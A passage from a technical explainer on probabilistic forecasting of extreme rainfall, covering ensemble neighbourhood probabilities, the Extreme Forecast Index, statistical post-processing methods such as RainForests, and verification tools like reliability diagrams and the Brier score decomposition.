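maximum probability = (members with at least one cell above the threshold) / N

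The neighbourhood average probability counts cells instead:

average probability = (cells above the threshold, summed over all members) / (N × M)

In an example from Schwartz's *Ensemble forecast verification*, an ensemble member has 8 of its 21 neighbouring cells above the threshold, so it contributes 100% to the maximum probability and 38% to the average probability. The maximum probability is the chance that the event happens somewhere within the radius, while the average probability is the chance for one cell, smoothed on the assumption that the model can't place the storm more precisely than the radius. The average probability can never exceed the maximum probability, and for rare, small storms it is usually much lower.

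In *Generating probabilistic forecasts from convection-allowing ensembles using neighborhood approaches*, Schwartz and Sobash (2017) found that some published studies had confused the two or hadn't stated which they used. Using real forecasts, they showed that the choice can change how well a model appears to perform.

The radius also needs care. In tests described in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics* (2013), radii of 50 to 80 km gave the most skilful rain probabilities, with the best result at 60 km. Those tests used neighbouring forecasts to improve the probability at a single site, which is closer to averaging than to taking the maximum. The maximum probability rises as the radius grows, because a larger area gives each ensemble member more chances to contain a storm. A large enough radius can therefore make almost any rainfall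 look likely.

On 27 June 2024, taking the maximum in 22 by 22 km boxes gave much stronger signals than the count at single cells, but also gave high probabilities to many places that stayed dry. Hess's statistical correction removed much of this false signal. The corrected forecast still missed the most intense rain, on the north German coast, because the ensemble gave no sign of it.

### The Extreme Forecast Index

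Counts above a fixed amount leave the forecaster to work out what is unusual for each place and season. ECMWF's Extreme Forecast Index (EFI) does this by comparing the whole ensemble with the model's own climate. ECMWF introduced it in the 2002 report *Detection of Abnormal Weather with an Extreme Forecast Index* and changed the formula the next year. The current version is

EFI = (2/π) ∫₀¹ [p − F(p)] / √(p(1 − p)) dp

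where F(p) is the share of members below the p-quantile of the model's climate. If the forecast is no different from an average day, 50% of members lie below the climate's median and 99% below its 99th percentile. F(p) then equals p throughout, and the index is 0. If every member is wetter than anything in the model's climate, F(p) is 0 throughout. The integral comes to π/2 and the index to 1. If every member is below the climate's entire range, the index is −1.

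The square root in the revised index gives more weight to the tails, with about five times as much at the 99th percentile as at the median. Zsótér (2006), in *Recent developments in extreme weather forecasting*, explains that users had criticised the original index for being too sensitive to shifts in the median and not sensitive enough to the rare values that cause the damage. In Zsótér's example, where 60% of members forecast the climate's record and the rest forecast its median, the original index is 0.19 and the revised index is 0.6.

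The reference is the model's climate rather than the observed one because the model has systematic errors. If it always produces half the real amount of heavy rain in a valley, both the forecast and the reference are halved, so an exceptional day still stands out in the index. In the 2006 version, ECMWF reran the model for 30 past years and used the 31 days around the forecast date, which gave 930 values per location. That is plenty for estimating the median but few for estimating the far tail of rainfall, where Zsótér found more sampling noise.

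ECMWF interprets extreme forecast index values of 0.5 to 0.8 as a sign that unusual weather is likely, and values above 0.8 as a sign of very unusual or extreme weather. These values aren't probabilities. In *The extreme forecast index applied to seasonal forecasts*, Dutra, Diamantakis and colleagues (2013) calculated the index for bell-shaped distributions. If the ensemble has the same spread as the climate, shifting its average up by one climate standard deviation gives an index of 0.42, and shifting it by two gives 0.74. With 50 members, sampling error alone typically moves the index by up to 0.08 either way.

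Dutra and colleagues also found that a narrower ensemble gets a higher index for the same shift. An overconfident ensemble therefore tends to produce an index that is too high. Comparing the ensemble with the model's climate won't remove this error, because that corrects for the amounts the model usually produces but not for members that are too alike on the day.

The index also stops growing once members reach the top of the model's climate, so a member with twice the record adds no more than one that equals it. For this reason ECMWF publishes a companion called the Shift of Tails (SOT). For heavy rain it is

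SOT = (Q90 of the ensemble − Q99 of the climate) / (Q99 of the climate − Q90 of the climate)

where Q90 and Q99 are the 90th and 99th percentiles. A positive value means that at least a tenth of the members exceed the climate's 99th percentile. ECMWF suggests concentrating on values above 0.5 for rain.

### Checking a single forecast step by step

Suppose a single forecast run predicts 180 mm of rain in a town tomorrow. A forecaster with a 50-member ensemble on a 9 km grid can check that prediction in five steps.

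1. **Restate the forecast as an event.** The run's exact total is a poor threshold, since a member with 175 mm describes the same disaster. The forecaster chooses 150 mm in the 24 hours from 06 UTC, and does so before looking at the members, to avoid picking a threshold that gives the expected answer.
2. **Count the members at the town.** Four of the 50 pass 150 mm in the town's grid cell, or 8%.
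3. **Widen the area.** Twenty of the 50 pass 150 mm somewhere within 50 km. The neighbourhood maximum probability is 40%.
4. **Compare with climatology, using the same event.** Suppose that in the model's reforecasts, 150 mm occurs once in 50 years in the town's cell and once in five years somewhere within 50 km. The usual daily chances are then about 0.005% and 0.05%. The forecast chance is roughly 1,500 times the usual one for the town and 700 times for the region.
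5. **Compare with earlier runs.** Suppose the runs from 24 and 12 hours ago had 14 and 18 members above 150 mm within 50 km. The signal is persistent and hasn't come from one odd starting state.

The region is at serious risk, but nobody knows where in it the worst rain will fall. The single run's extreme storm is realistic, but its placement over the town is only one of many possibilities. A circle of 50 km radius holds about 97 cells of this grid. If each of the 20 stormy members has about 20 cells above 150 mm, a storm placed at random in the circle would cover the town about 21% of the time. The town is hit in four of the 20 stormy members, or 20%, so the ensemble gives no reason to think it is more likely to be hit than anywhere else in the circle. The neighbourhood average probability would be 20 × 20 / (50 × 97), or about 8%, which matches the four of 50 members that hit the town.

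Maps of the individual members could change this conclusion. If 18 of the 20 storms lie along a mountain range north of the town, the location is fairly well known and the warning belongs there.

The 40% refers to cell averages. A cell that averages more than 150 mm must contain at least one point above 150 mm, and cells with lower averages may contain one too. If the ensemble is otherwise reliable, the chance that some spot within 50 km receives more than 150 mm is higher than 40%. For a single gauge in the town, the chance could be above or below 8%, and ecPoint is better for estimating it.

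In the fifth step, a rise from 14 to 18 to 20 members doesn't mean that the next run will have more. If successive probabilities are calibrated and make full use of the available information, the latest one already takes account of the trend. If it didn't, the forecaster could improve it by extending the trend. A sudden change deserves suspicion, as the last drop in probability before the Valencia flood showed, but a new run may also have used better observations.

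### When the single run is dry

The same steps apply when the single run gives 2 mm. Suppose five of the 50 members pass 150 mm at the town while the other 45 average 5 mm. The ensemble then gives a 10% chance of an event that the model normally produces there once in 50 years, and the dry run barely reduces that chance. If that run is the control, adding it changes the estimate from 5/50 to 5/51, or about 9.8%.

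The danger is hard to see in most summary figures. If the five wet members average 170 mm, the ensemble average is about 22 mm and the median is close to zero. If the other 45 members equal the median of the model's climate and the five wet members equal its maximum, the EFI is 0.1, barely outside sampling error.

The SOT is the better index here, but it can be unstable when about a tenth of the members predict extreme rain. Suppose the climate's 90th and 99th percentiles at the town are 20 and 60 mm. With six wet members, the ensemble's 90th percentile might be 150 mm, which gives an SOT of 2.3. With four, it might be 5 mm, which gives −1.4. Because a difference of two members can reverse the signal, the forecaster should look at the wet members themselves. If the same low-pressure system stalls offshore in all of them, the forecaster can watch for that in the next observations.

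### When no member reaches the forecast amount

Suppose instead that the single run gives 180 mm and no member passes 150 mm, even within 50 km. The forecaster may conclude that the run is an outlier and shouldn't be presented as the expected outcome. But more than 150 mm could still fall, because 50 members can easily miss a rare event.

If no ensemble member reaches an extreme total forecast by a single model run, that is weaker evidence against the forecast when the ensemble can't produce such totals. A single run on a 3 km grid can simulate intense rain that a 9 km ensemble smooths out, so it is fairer to compare how rare the totals are in each model than to compare millimetres. For example, the fine-grid model might forecast 180 mm for a town, a 20-year total in that model, while the ensemble's own 20-year total there is 110 mm. The forecaster should then count the members above 110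 mm. If ten members pass 110 mm, the ensemble supports a rare event and the disagreement may come mostly from the grid. If none passes even 50 mm, the forecasts differ on whether there will be a storm at all.

When every member is dry, neither ecPoint nor a wider radius will show the storm, so the forecaster has to look outside the ensemble. A single run that started six hours later than the ensemble may have used observations that the members lacked, and a fine-grid ensemble or another centre's model may predict the storm. If these are also dry, and so were earlier runs of the model that predicted 180 mm, that total is probably an outlier. The forecaster can then give it a low but nonzero probability while waiting for the next run.

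## Correcting biased and overconfident probabilities

Probabilities calculated by counting ensemble members reflect the model's biases, and they are overconfident when the members are too alike. Forecasting centres therefore compare past forecasts with the rain that fell and use the differences to adjust new forecasts, a step that meteorologists call post-processing.

The size of the adjustment needed varies by place. Wang, Tzeng and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Distributions from Sample-Based Generators*, checked ECMWF's 50-member ensemble against ERA5 for 24-hour rain one day ahead, using forecasts from 2018 to 2022. They measured how often the outcome fell within the middle 90% of the members' range. With a perfect 50-member ensemble, this would happen about 88% of the time. In four grid cells covering Taiwan, each roughly 160 km wide, it happened between 73% and 82% of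 the time, so the ensemble's spread was too small. For average rain over Europe it happened 93% of the time, so the spread was slightly too large. Widening every forecast by the same factor would therefore improve the forecasts for Taiwan but worsen those for Europe.

### Regression on the ensemble's mean and spread

One standard method replaces the members with a smooth distribution whose centre and width depend on the ensemble. For temperature the distribution is a bell curve:

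centre = a + b × (ensemble mean)

variance = c + d × (ensemble variance)

Past forecasts and observations determine the four numbers. The first two correct bias, and the other two set how much weight the ensemble's spread gets. If the spread doesn't predict the size of the error, d is near zero and the forecast's uncertainty comes mainly from c, which reflects the typical past error. Kocsis and Baran used this form for wind speed, with the bell curve cut off at zero.

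Rain needs a different distribution because of its spike at zero and its long upper tail. The censored, shifted gamma has both. A gamma distribution covers only positive amounts and has a long right-hand tail. Its mean μ and standard deviation σ fix its shape k = μ²/σ² and its scale θ = σ²/μ. The statistician slides the whole curve to the left by a distance δ, which pushes part of it below zero, and then counts everything below zero as exactly zero. If X follows the gamma distribution, the rainfall is

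Y = max(0, X − δ)

If G is the cumulative gamma distribution, the two probabilities a forecaster wants are

chance of no rain = G(δ)

chance of more than t = 1 − G(t + δ)

The regression links the gamma to the ensemble's mean m and spread s. A simple version is

μ = a + b × m

σ = c × √μ + d × s

The square root makes the distribution wider on wet days, when errors are larger. Forecasting systems in use often add other predictors, such as the share of ensemble members that predict any rain.

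Suppose past forecasts for the town give a = 3, b = 0.95, c = 1.73, d = 1.66 and δ = 5, with amounts in millimetres. Today's ensemble averages 60 mm with a spread of 10 mm. The formulas give μ = 60 and σ = 30, so k = 4 and θ = 15. The chance of more than 100 mm is about 8%, and the chance of more than 150 mm is about 0.8%. In the earlier example, using the spread alone gave a 1 in 30,000 chance of more than 100 mm.

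To find the five numbers, a computer starts from a guess and works out the forecast distribution for every past day in the training data. It scores each distribution against the rain that fell, usually with the CRPS, which measures the distance between the whole distribution and the outcome. It then averages the scores, changes the numbers slightly and repeats until the average stops falling. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2026) notes that fitting with the CRPS tends to give narrower distributions than fitting by maximum likelihood, the other common choice.

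The method has two weaknesses for extreme rain. The regression uses only the ensemble's mean and spread, so it can treat an ensemble with a few very wet members the same as one whose members generally disagree. The probabilities of the heaviest rain also come from the shape of the gamma curve, because the training data contain hardly any such cases. In the example, if all 50 members are dry, the corrected forecast gives an 81% chance of no rain and a 0.7% chance of more than 10 mm, which is sensible. But it gives a chance of only about 6 in 10 million billion for more than 100 mm, and ensembles miss such storms far more often than that.

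### Quantile mapping

Quantile mapping corrects amounts one member at a time. It finds how unusual the forecast amount is for the model and replaces it with the amount that is equally unusual at the gauge:

corrected amount = F_obs⁻¹(F_model(x))

F_model and F_obs are the long-run cumulative distributions of the model's rain and the observed rain. If the model's rain exceeds 80 mm on one day in a thousand and the gauge's rain exceeds 130 mm equally often, the method changes a member's 80 mm to 130 mm. Rare amounts stay equally rare after the correction, which suits a model that produces storms at the right times but makes them too weak.

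Quantile mapping does not correct overconfidence, because it uses only the long-run distributions of forecasts and observations. Shuffling the model's past forecasts among the days would remove any connection with the weather but leave both distributions, and therefore the mapping, unchanged. If the mapping raised 80 mm to 130 mm before the shuffle, it would still do so afterwards, when the forecasts were worthless. When all 50 members forecast 80 mm, all 50 become 130 mm, and the ensemble has no more spread than before. Quantile mapping therefore needs a second step that widens the ensemble according to its past errors. It also needs an assumption about forecasts higher than any on record, which have no matching percentile.

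### RainForests

Machine-learning methods can estimate each exceedance probability directly, without assuming a gamma or any other distribution shape. The Australian Bureau of Meteorology does this in its daily rainfall forecasts with RainForests, a system that uses decision trees. A tree sorts cases by yes-or-no questions, such as whether the raw forecast exceeds 30 mm and then whether the wind is light. Cases with the same answers end up in the same group, called a leaf, and the tree's prediction for a new case depends on how often past cases in its leaf exceeded the threshold. RainForests uses gradient boosting, in which each new tree corrects the errors left by the trees before it. It builds up to 400 trees for each threshold, with at most five leaves each. It then joins the probabilities for the different thresholds into one distribution, making sure that a higher threshold never gets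 a higher probability than a lower one.

Esperson and Trotta (2026), in *Machine-learned forecasting and post-processing*, tested whether RainForests works as well on a learned model as on a physics-based one. They applied it to two single forecasts from ECMWF, the learned AIFS (about 28 km grid) and the physics-based HRES (about 11 km grid), using 26 thresholds from 0.05 to 500 mm in 24 hours, for one to ten days ahead. The trees were trained on data from 762 rain gauges over seven months between March 2024 and May 2025, and tested on five other months. Because the targets were gauge readings, the probabilities already account for the difference between rain averaged over a grid cell and rain at a point. The inputs were the total rain, the rain from the model's thunderstorm formulas, the wind a few kilometres up and the clear-sky sunshine, which indicates season and latitude. HRES had one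 extra input, a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms.

After correction, AIFS had the better CRPS at every lead time, though the gap narrowed as lead time increased. The table gives Brier scores for forecasts one day ahead, in millionths.

| Rain in 24 hours | Corrected AIFS | Corrected HRES |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mm | 10,800 | 11,400 |
| 50 mm | 2,390 | 2,530 |
| 100 mm | 493 | 522 |
| 200 mm | 61 | 67 |
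| 300 mm | 7.3 | 11.8 |
| 350 mm | 2.3 | 0.6 |
| 400 mm | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| 500 mm | 0.02 | 0.17 |

At 50 and 100 mm, AIFS has a better Brier score than HRES, by about 5.5%. HRES scores better at 350 and 400 mm, and AIFS scores better again above that. Esperson and Trotta attribute the noise at these thresholds to sparse data. The test had at most about 120,000 gauge-days, so a single complete miss would add at least about 8 millionths to the score. The scores from 350 mm upwards are so far below this that almost certainly no gauge passed 350 mm in the test. With no events, the Brier score is just the average of the squared forecast probabilities, so HRES scored better at 350 mm because its probabilities were smaller.

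By the same arithmetic, the gap of 29 millionths at 100 mm equals about three and a half complete misses, and one storm can soak several neighbouring gauges, so this result calls for caution. The result at 50 mm is stronger because the gap there equals about 17 misses. AIFS also led at every threshold from 0.2 to 300 mm, but these aren't independent tests, because rainfall above 100 mm also exceeds every lower threshold.

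Calibration at the heavier amounts is also uncertain. For 25 mm one day ahead, both corrected forecasts were well calibrated at low probabilities, but high probabilities, whose reliability matters most to a forecaster, were too rare to judge. Five days ahead, both forecasts were less well calibrated by a similar amount.

Applying the same correction to two models also shows how much of the difference between them was removable bias. In Australia, correction reduced the typical error of HRES more than that of AIFS, which ECMWF had already trained to minimise squared error, but AIFS stayed ahead. For wind, Kocsis and Baran compared ECMWF's two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. The physics-based ensemble was substantially better at every lead time out to 15 days before correction, but its lead was much smaller afterwards and mostly significant only in the first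 days. In both studies the weaker raw forecast gained more from correction, so comparing raw forecasts exaggerates the difference that users of corrected forecasts would see.

### Why correction damps extremes

Between 1 and 3 July 2025, more than 200 mm of rain fell in 24 hours on parts of the New South Wales coast. One day ahead, the raw AIFS and HRES forecasts looked very similar, and both came close to the shape and intensity of the rain in satellite estimates. Correcting them with RainForests made both worse by drastically reducing the predicted rainfall. The corrected AIFS forecast was more accurate than the corrected HRES forecast because it kept more of the rain.

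Part of the cut arises because Esperson and Trotta's corrected maps show the average of each forecast distribution. If a gauge has a 30% chance of 200 mm and a 70% chance of 20 mm, the average is 74 mm. That looks like a severe cut from a raw forecast of 200 mm, but a 30% chance of 200 mm is a serious warning. The corrected probabilities of 150 or 200 mm would test RainForests better in this storm, but Esperson and Trotta don't report them. They also chose the storm because the rain was extreme. On other days, when a raw run forecasts 200 mm and little falls, a cut of the same size improves the forecast.

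The rest of the cut comes from the shortage of extreme cases. The training set had about 160,000 gauge-days. An amount that each gauge reaches once in ten years would appear about 44 times in that set, and a 50-year amount about nine times, probably in a handful of storms. If the trees for 150 mm put all raw forecasts above 90 mm in one leaf, and that leaf holds 50 past gauge-days, five of them above 150 mm, then any new forecast in the leaf gets a chance of about 10%, whether the raw amount is 95 mm or 210 mm. Perhaps most forecasts above 200 mm come true, but the trees would need a separate leaf to reflect this, and two or three cases aren't enough to justify one. The 10% is calibrated for the whole group, but it is too high for the forecasts of 95 mm and too low for those of 210 mm.

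A regression damps extremes more smoothly. If observed rainfall has averaged 70% of the forecast amount when heavy rain was predicted, the fitted line applies that reduction to every heavy forecast, including any that are correct. The reduction grows with lead time as the raw forecasts become less reliable. At the longer lead times, RainForests tended to reduce every HRES forecast above about 20 mm.

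AIFS lost less to damping than HRES because its raw forecasts agreed better with the gauges, so the trees had learned to give them more weight. Improving the raw forecast is therefore one way to reduce damping, and the other ways involve changing the training.

### Remedies and what they cost

The first remedy is to make the correction pay for errors in the tail. Wessel and colleagues define a forecast as calibrated in the tail above a threshold t if it meets two conditions. Events above t must occur as often as the forecasts imply on average:

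P(Y > t) = E[1 − F(t)]

Here F is the forecast's cumulative distribution. Also, when an event does pass t, its size must fit the part of the forecast distribution above t. To check this, they rescale that part so that it is a distribution of its own,

F_t(x) = [F(x) − F(t)] / [1 − F(t)]

and test whether the values of F_t at the observed amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A forecast can pass the usual calibration checks and fail these, because the many ordinary days hide the few extreme ones.

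They tested two changes to the training score using three-day-ahead wind speed forecasts at 124 British stations, setting t to 12.5 m/s, roughly the 97.5th percentile. The first adds to the CRPS a penalty for miscalibration in the tail. The second counts the part of the CRPS above t several times. They applied both to the regression method described above, a neural network that outputs the same kind of distribution, and a generative network that outputs samples. The table compares each result with the same model trained on the plain CRPS.

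| Correction model | Change to the training score | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | Tail penalty | 65% lower | 187% higher | 4.8% worse |
| Regression | Extra weight above t | 45% lower | 14% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Tail penalty | 2% lower | 16% higher | 0.1% worse |
| Neural network | Extra weight above t | 49% lower | 10% lower | 0.1% worse |
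| Generative network | Tail penalty | 57% lower | 42% higher | 1.0% worse |
| Generative network | Extra weight above t | 49% lower | 1% lower | 0.2% worse |

The extra weight is the better choice because it roughly halves the miscalibration in the tail with almost no loss of skill. The 187% is less worrying than it looks, because the regression's overall calibration was good to begin with and its tail calibration was poor. Neither change made the forecasts of strong wind much more accurate, since the part of the score above t improved by less than half a percent at most. Users therefore get better calibrated probabilities for extremes but can predict them hardly any better.

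Wessel and colleagues also trained the neural network 100 times from different random starting values. The 100 versions had almost the same CRPS and overall calibration, but in the tail some were reasonably calibrated and others severely miscalibrated. A centre that picks its network by these scores could therefore end up with one of the severely miscalibrated ones. Rain that causes floods is far rarer than wind above the 97.5th percentile, and no training score can make up for the lack of examples.

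Reforecasts let statisticians learn the present model's errors from decades of past storms. Producing them takes computing time but doesn't reduce skill, as long as the reforecasts behave like the live forecasts. They may not if they have fewer members or start from poorer estimates of the atmosphere. Reforecasts also go out of date when the model is upgraded. ECMWF improved AIFS's rainfall forecasts in August 2025, just after the period Esperson and Trotta used, so a correction fitted to the old version would partly correct faults that no longer exist. Learned models need little computing to rerun, but they perform better on the years they trained on than on new weather, so a correction based on those years would underestimate their errors.

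Even long reforecasts contain few extremes for one place. Two dates a week over 20 years give about 2,080 days, with an average of about 0.6 ten-year rainfalls among them. Statisticians therefore pool data from many sites. According to Kocsis and Baran, a correction fitted to one site usually beats one fitted to a whole region if the site has enough data, and a single correction doesn't suit a large and varied area. A common compromise is to group sites with similar climates or similar forecast errors. Pooling loses skill because it ignores local detail, such as a valley where the model always forecasts too little rain.

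Esperson and Trotta also pooled lead times. The original RainForests method fits separate trees for every combination of lead time and threshold, which here meant 260 models. They also tried 26 models, one for each threshold, with lead time as an input, which gave each model ten times as much data. The pooled version had a better CRPS at every lead time except ten days, with the largest gains at short range, and it reduced a tendency to forecast a little rain where none fell. However, pooling helps less than ten times as many independent data would, because it repeats the same storms at each lead time and adds no new ones.

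The last remedy is to check the corrected forecasts against cases not used in the correction, and then adjust them again. Wang and colleagues split 3,649 forecasts at random into three sets. They used the first to fit a regression that shifts and stretches the ensemble members. They used the second to record where each observed amount ranked among the 50 adjusted members. If the forecasts were calibrated, the ranks would be evenly spread. If 10% of the outcomes fell among the top 4% of ranks, the method would give the wettest members more weight. They kept the third set for testing.

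For the four Taiwan cells, the middle 90% of the range now contained the outcome 89% of the time on average, up from 76%, and was about a third wider. The Brier skill score, which measures improvement over long-run frequencies, rose from 0.65 to 0.67 for 10 mm and from 0.62 to 0.64 for 20 mm, but didn't change for 40 mm. Each cell passed 80 mm only four to seven times in the test, too few to judge skill at that threshold.

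So recalibration didn't reduce skill here, but it didn't improve it for the heavier amounts either. It also has other drawbacks. Cases held back for the second adjustment can't be used to fit the first, which matters most when extremes are scarce. Changing the members' weights can't extend the forecast beyond the wettest adjusted member, apart from a little that Wang and colleagues add by smoothing. Calibration is guaranteed only on average over all cases, so the forecasts could still be overconfident in typhoons and too cautious in drizzle. The test was also easier than real forecasting, because the ensemble started every 12 hours and the rainfall totals covered 24. Consecutive cases therefore overlapped by 12 hours, and the random split often put one in the test set and its neighbour in a set used for fitting.

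### Probabilities from one forecast

Post-processing can also produce probabilities without an ensemble, as RainForests does. The Weather Company, an American forecasting firm, runs a global physics-based model called GRAF with a 4 km grid over the United States. To avoid the computation an ensemble would need on such a grid, the company's Thomas Hamill trained a neural network to produce hourly probabilities from a single run. *High-resolution Calibrated Probabilistic Hourly Precipitation from a Deterministic Forecast* (Hamill, 2026) describes how the network relates maps of forecast rain, terrain and humidity, about 400 km across, to gauge-corrected radar estimates. Because the maps include each point's surroundings, the network can allow for storms that the model has put in slightly the wrong place.

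For each point and hour the network outputs a chance p₀ of no rain and two gamma distributions, one for light rain and one for heavy. If w is the weight of the light one, and F₁ and F₂ are the two cumulative distributions, the chance of more than t is

P(Y > t) = (1 − p₀) × {w[1 − F₁(t)] + (1 − w)[1 − F₂(t)]}

Hamill fitted the network by maximum likelihood, since the CRPS has no simple formula for this mixture.

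He compared the network with a simpler method that averaged the single run over neighbourhoods, with a smoothing distance of 65 to 110 km. Both methods were well calibrated. The network's advantage was largest in the mountains. For more than 5 mm of precipitation in an hour over the roughest tenth of the terrain, its Brier skill score was between about 0.10 and 0.20 out to 48 hours, 25% to 55% higher than the smoothed forecast's. On smoother ground the two scores were closer, and both had fallen below 0.10 by 48 hours. In a snowstorm on the eastern slopes of the Colorado Rockies, the network put the highest probabilities on those slopes, while smoothing spread moderate probabilities over to the western side.

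These results stop at 5 mm an hour, well below the rates that cause flash floods, and even at that amount the highest probabilities were too rare to evaluate reliably. The network also works from a single run, so it lacks the information in an ensemble's spread. It learns how wrong similar forecasts usually are but has no direct sign that today's atmosphere is unusually hard to predict, so it can't replace an ensemble as a check on one confident forecast.

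Flood managers often need rainfall totals over several hours, and adding up hourly probabilities doesn't give the probability of a total. If each of six hours has a 50% chance of rain, the chance of some rain in the period is 98% if the hours are independent, but 50% if they are always wet or dry together. Hamill (2026), in *Six-hourly Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts Created from Hourly Probabilities*, trained a second, much smaller network to learn how the hours depend on one another, and compared its forecasts with ones that assumed independence. In forecasts twelve hours ahead, at least 0.25 mm fell only about 77% of the time when the independent method gave it a 90% chance, and about 90% of the time when the network did.

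Hamill explains why he didn't just recalibrate the independent forecasts. Recalibration would lower their 90% probabilities to about 77%, and the corrected forecasts could then rarely go much higher, even on days that justified near-certainty. The network's 90% forecasts could be reliable because it used extra information, such as whether the forecast rain formed one broad area or scattered cells. Recalibration alone removes overconfidence by lowering the probabilities, whereas new information can show which high probabilities are justified.

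The evidence is weaker for heavier rain. At 10 mm in six hours, the network's Brier skill score was 0.015 to 0.02 higher than the independent method's. At the same threshold, the scores of five versions of the network that differed only in their random starting values varied by 0.019 at 72 hours. The network's forecasts of 10 mm two days ahead were also underconfident. When it gave an 80% chance, that much rain fell 88% of the time.

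## Measuring calibration and skill

Forecasting centres compare their past forecasts with what happened to find out whether an ensemble is overconfident and whether a correction has helped. They measure both calibration and skill, which is how much better the forecasts are than a simple alternative, such as giving the event's long-run frequency every day. A forecast can have one without the other, so the centres use several tests, usually drawing diagrams before calculating scores.

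Suppose a forecaster uses a 50-member ensemble to estimate the chance of more than 25 mm of rain in a town on each of 100 days. On each of 10 days, 25 members exceed 25 mm, so the forecast chance is 50%, and more than 25 mm falls on three of those days. On each of the other 90 days, one member exceeds 25 mm, so the forecast chance is 2%, and more than 25 mm falls on two of those days. Rainfall therefore exceeds 25 mm on 5% of all days.

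### The reliability diagram

To draw a reliability diagram, a verifier sorts the forecasts into groups with similar probabilities and calculates how often the event happened in each group:

observed frequency in group k = events in group k / forecasts in group k

The verifier then plots this frequency against the forecast probability. Calibrated forecasts lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. The town's forecasts give two points. The point for the 2% forecasts is almost on the diagonal, with an observed frequency of 2.2%, while the point for the 50% forecasts is far below it, at 30%. A 50% forecast can easily be overconfident here because it is ten times the usual chance.

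An overconfident ensemble typically produces a reliability curve flatter than the diagonal, because events happen more often than forecast when the forecast probability is low and less often when it is high. A curve below the diagonal everywhere points instead to a general bias towards too much rain.

Stovern, Hamill and Smith (2023), in *Improving National Blend of Models Probabilistic Precipitation Forecasts*, found the flat curve in GEFS, NOAA's physics-based global ensemble. They checked version 12 over the United States with forecasts for December 2017 to November 2019. For any measurable rain in six hours, forecast probabilities above about 20% were too high and those below were too low. Probabilities of more than 10 mm were also too high. They suspect that the ensemble has too little spread, but part of the problem may be the mismatch between the model's grid of about 25 km and the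 3 km grid of the rainfall maps used for checking.

A reliability diagram can't show whether forecasts are useful. If extreme rain falls on 5% of days, forecasting 5% every day would put a single point on the diagonal. Verifiers therefore add a bar chart of how often each probability was forecast. Pooling regions can also hide faults. In Stovern and colleagues' results for any rain, the high probabilities that were too high came more from the eastern United States, and the low probabilities that were too low came more from the west, so the national curve describes neither region well.

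### The rank histogram

The rank histogram tests the whole ensemble without requiring a rainfall threshold. The verifier orders the 50 members from driest to wettest and finds where the observed amount falls among them, which gives a rank from 1 to 51. If the real atmosphere behaves like one more member, every rank is equally likely, and over many days the histogram is flat.

If the members are too alike, the observation often lands outside their range, and the histogram is U-shaped. Too much spread gives a hump in the middle, and a bias gives a slope. Kocsis and Baran condense the departure from flatness into a reliability index:

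index = sum over all ranks of |ρ_r − 1/(K + 1)|

where ρ_r is the share of cases with rank r and K is the number of members. A flat histogram has an index of 0.

Over the town's 100 days, the observation would fall outside the range of a calibrated 50-member ensemble about four times (100 × 2/51). If it fell outside 15 times, the ensemble would almost certainly have a fault. But the full shape of the rank histogram would be hard to interpret, since each rank would have only about two cases.

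Dry days make the test weaker for rain than for temperature. When several members equal the observation, the verifier picks one of the tied ranks at random. If the gauge and all 50 members are dry, the rank is a random number from 1 to 51. If 70 of the 100 days are like this, they add equally to every bar of the histogram on average, and only the other 30 days can reveal a fault.

A U-shaped rank histogram can have causes other than too little spread. An ensemble that is too wet in summer and too dry in winter produces one, and so does a perfect forecast of grid-cell averages when compared with gauge readings. A flat histogram can also hide poor calibration in heavy rain. Stovern and colleagues counted how often each member, ranked by wetness, came closest to the observed amount, and the shape of this histogram kept changing as the forecast rain increased. They corrected the ensemble using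 a single histogram for moderate and heavy cases, and they think this may be why the correction did not make the probabilities of more than 25 mm more reliable.

### The spread-skill ratio

The spread-skill ratio compares how far the members differ with how wrong their average is:

ratio = √[V / (E − V/M)]

V is the average variance of the ensemble, E is the average squared error of the ensemble mean, and M is the number of members. Subtracting V/M removes the extra error that comes from averaging a limited number of members. The ratio is 1 for an ensemble whose spread matches its error and below 1 for an overconfident one. For the earlier ensemble, with a spread of 10 mm and a typical error of 40 mm, it is about 0.25.

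Because the ratio compares two averages, too little spread in some forecasts can cancel too much in others. Suppose that on 50 of the 100 days the spread is 10 mm and the typical error is 20 mm, and on the other 50 the spread is 20 mm and the typical error is 10 mm. The ratio is almost exactly 1, although the spread is wrong every day. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) report such a mixture in *The Development of the NCEP Global Ensemble Forecast System Version 12*. They found that the new GEFS had too little spread for the broad pressure pattern of the northern hemisphere but too much for low-level winds in the tropics.

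The ratio uses squared amounts, so a single rainstorm can determine the result. One day with an error of 100 mm counts as much as 100 days with errors of 10 mm. Bias also adds to the error, so a low ratio may mean that the ensemble needs shifting rather than widening.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

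BS = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

| Forecast | Outcome | Days | Squared difference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Event | 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 50% | No event | 7 | 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 2% | Event | 2 | 0.9604 | 1.9208 |
| 2% | No event | 88 | 0.0004 | 0.0352 |

The totals add up to 4.456, so the Brier score over the 100 days is 0.0446. The two events that the forecaster thought very unlikely contribute 43% of the score.

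A verifier can split the score into three parts, using the same groups as the reliability diagram:

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) × Σ n_k (p_k − ō_k)²

resolution = (1/N) × Σ n_k (ō_k − ō)²

uncertainty = ō (1 − ō)

Here n_k is the number of forecasts in group k, p_k is their probability, ō_k is how often the event happened in that group, and ō is how often it happened overall. Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate high-risk days from low-risk days, so higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the weather.

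For the town, reliability is 0.0040, resolution is 0.0069 and uncertainty is 0.0475. Nearly all of the reliability term comes from the 10 days with a 50% forecast. If the forecaster had said 30% on those days and 2.2% on the others, reliability would be zero and the score would fall to 0.0406. Resolution would not change, because the forecaster would still be picking out the same 10 days, so the improvement would come entirely from removing overconfidence.

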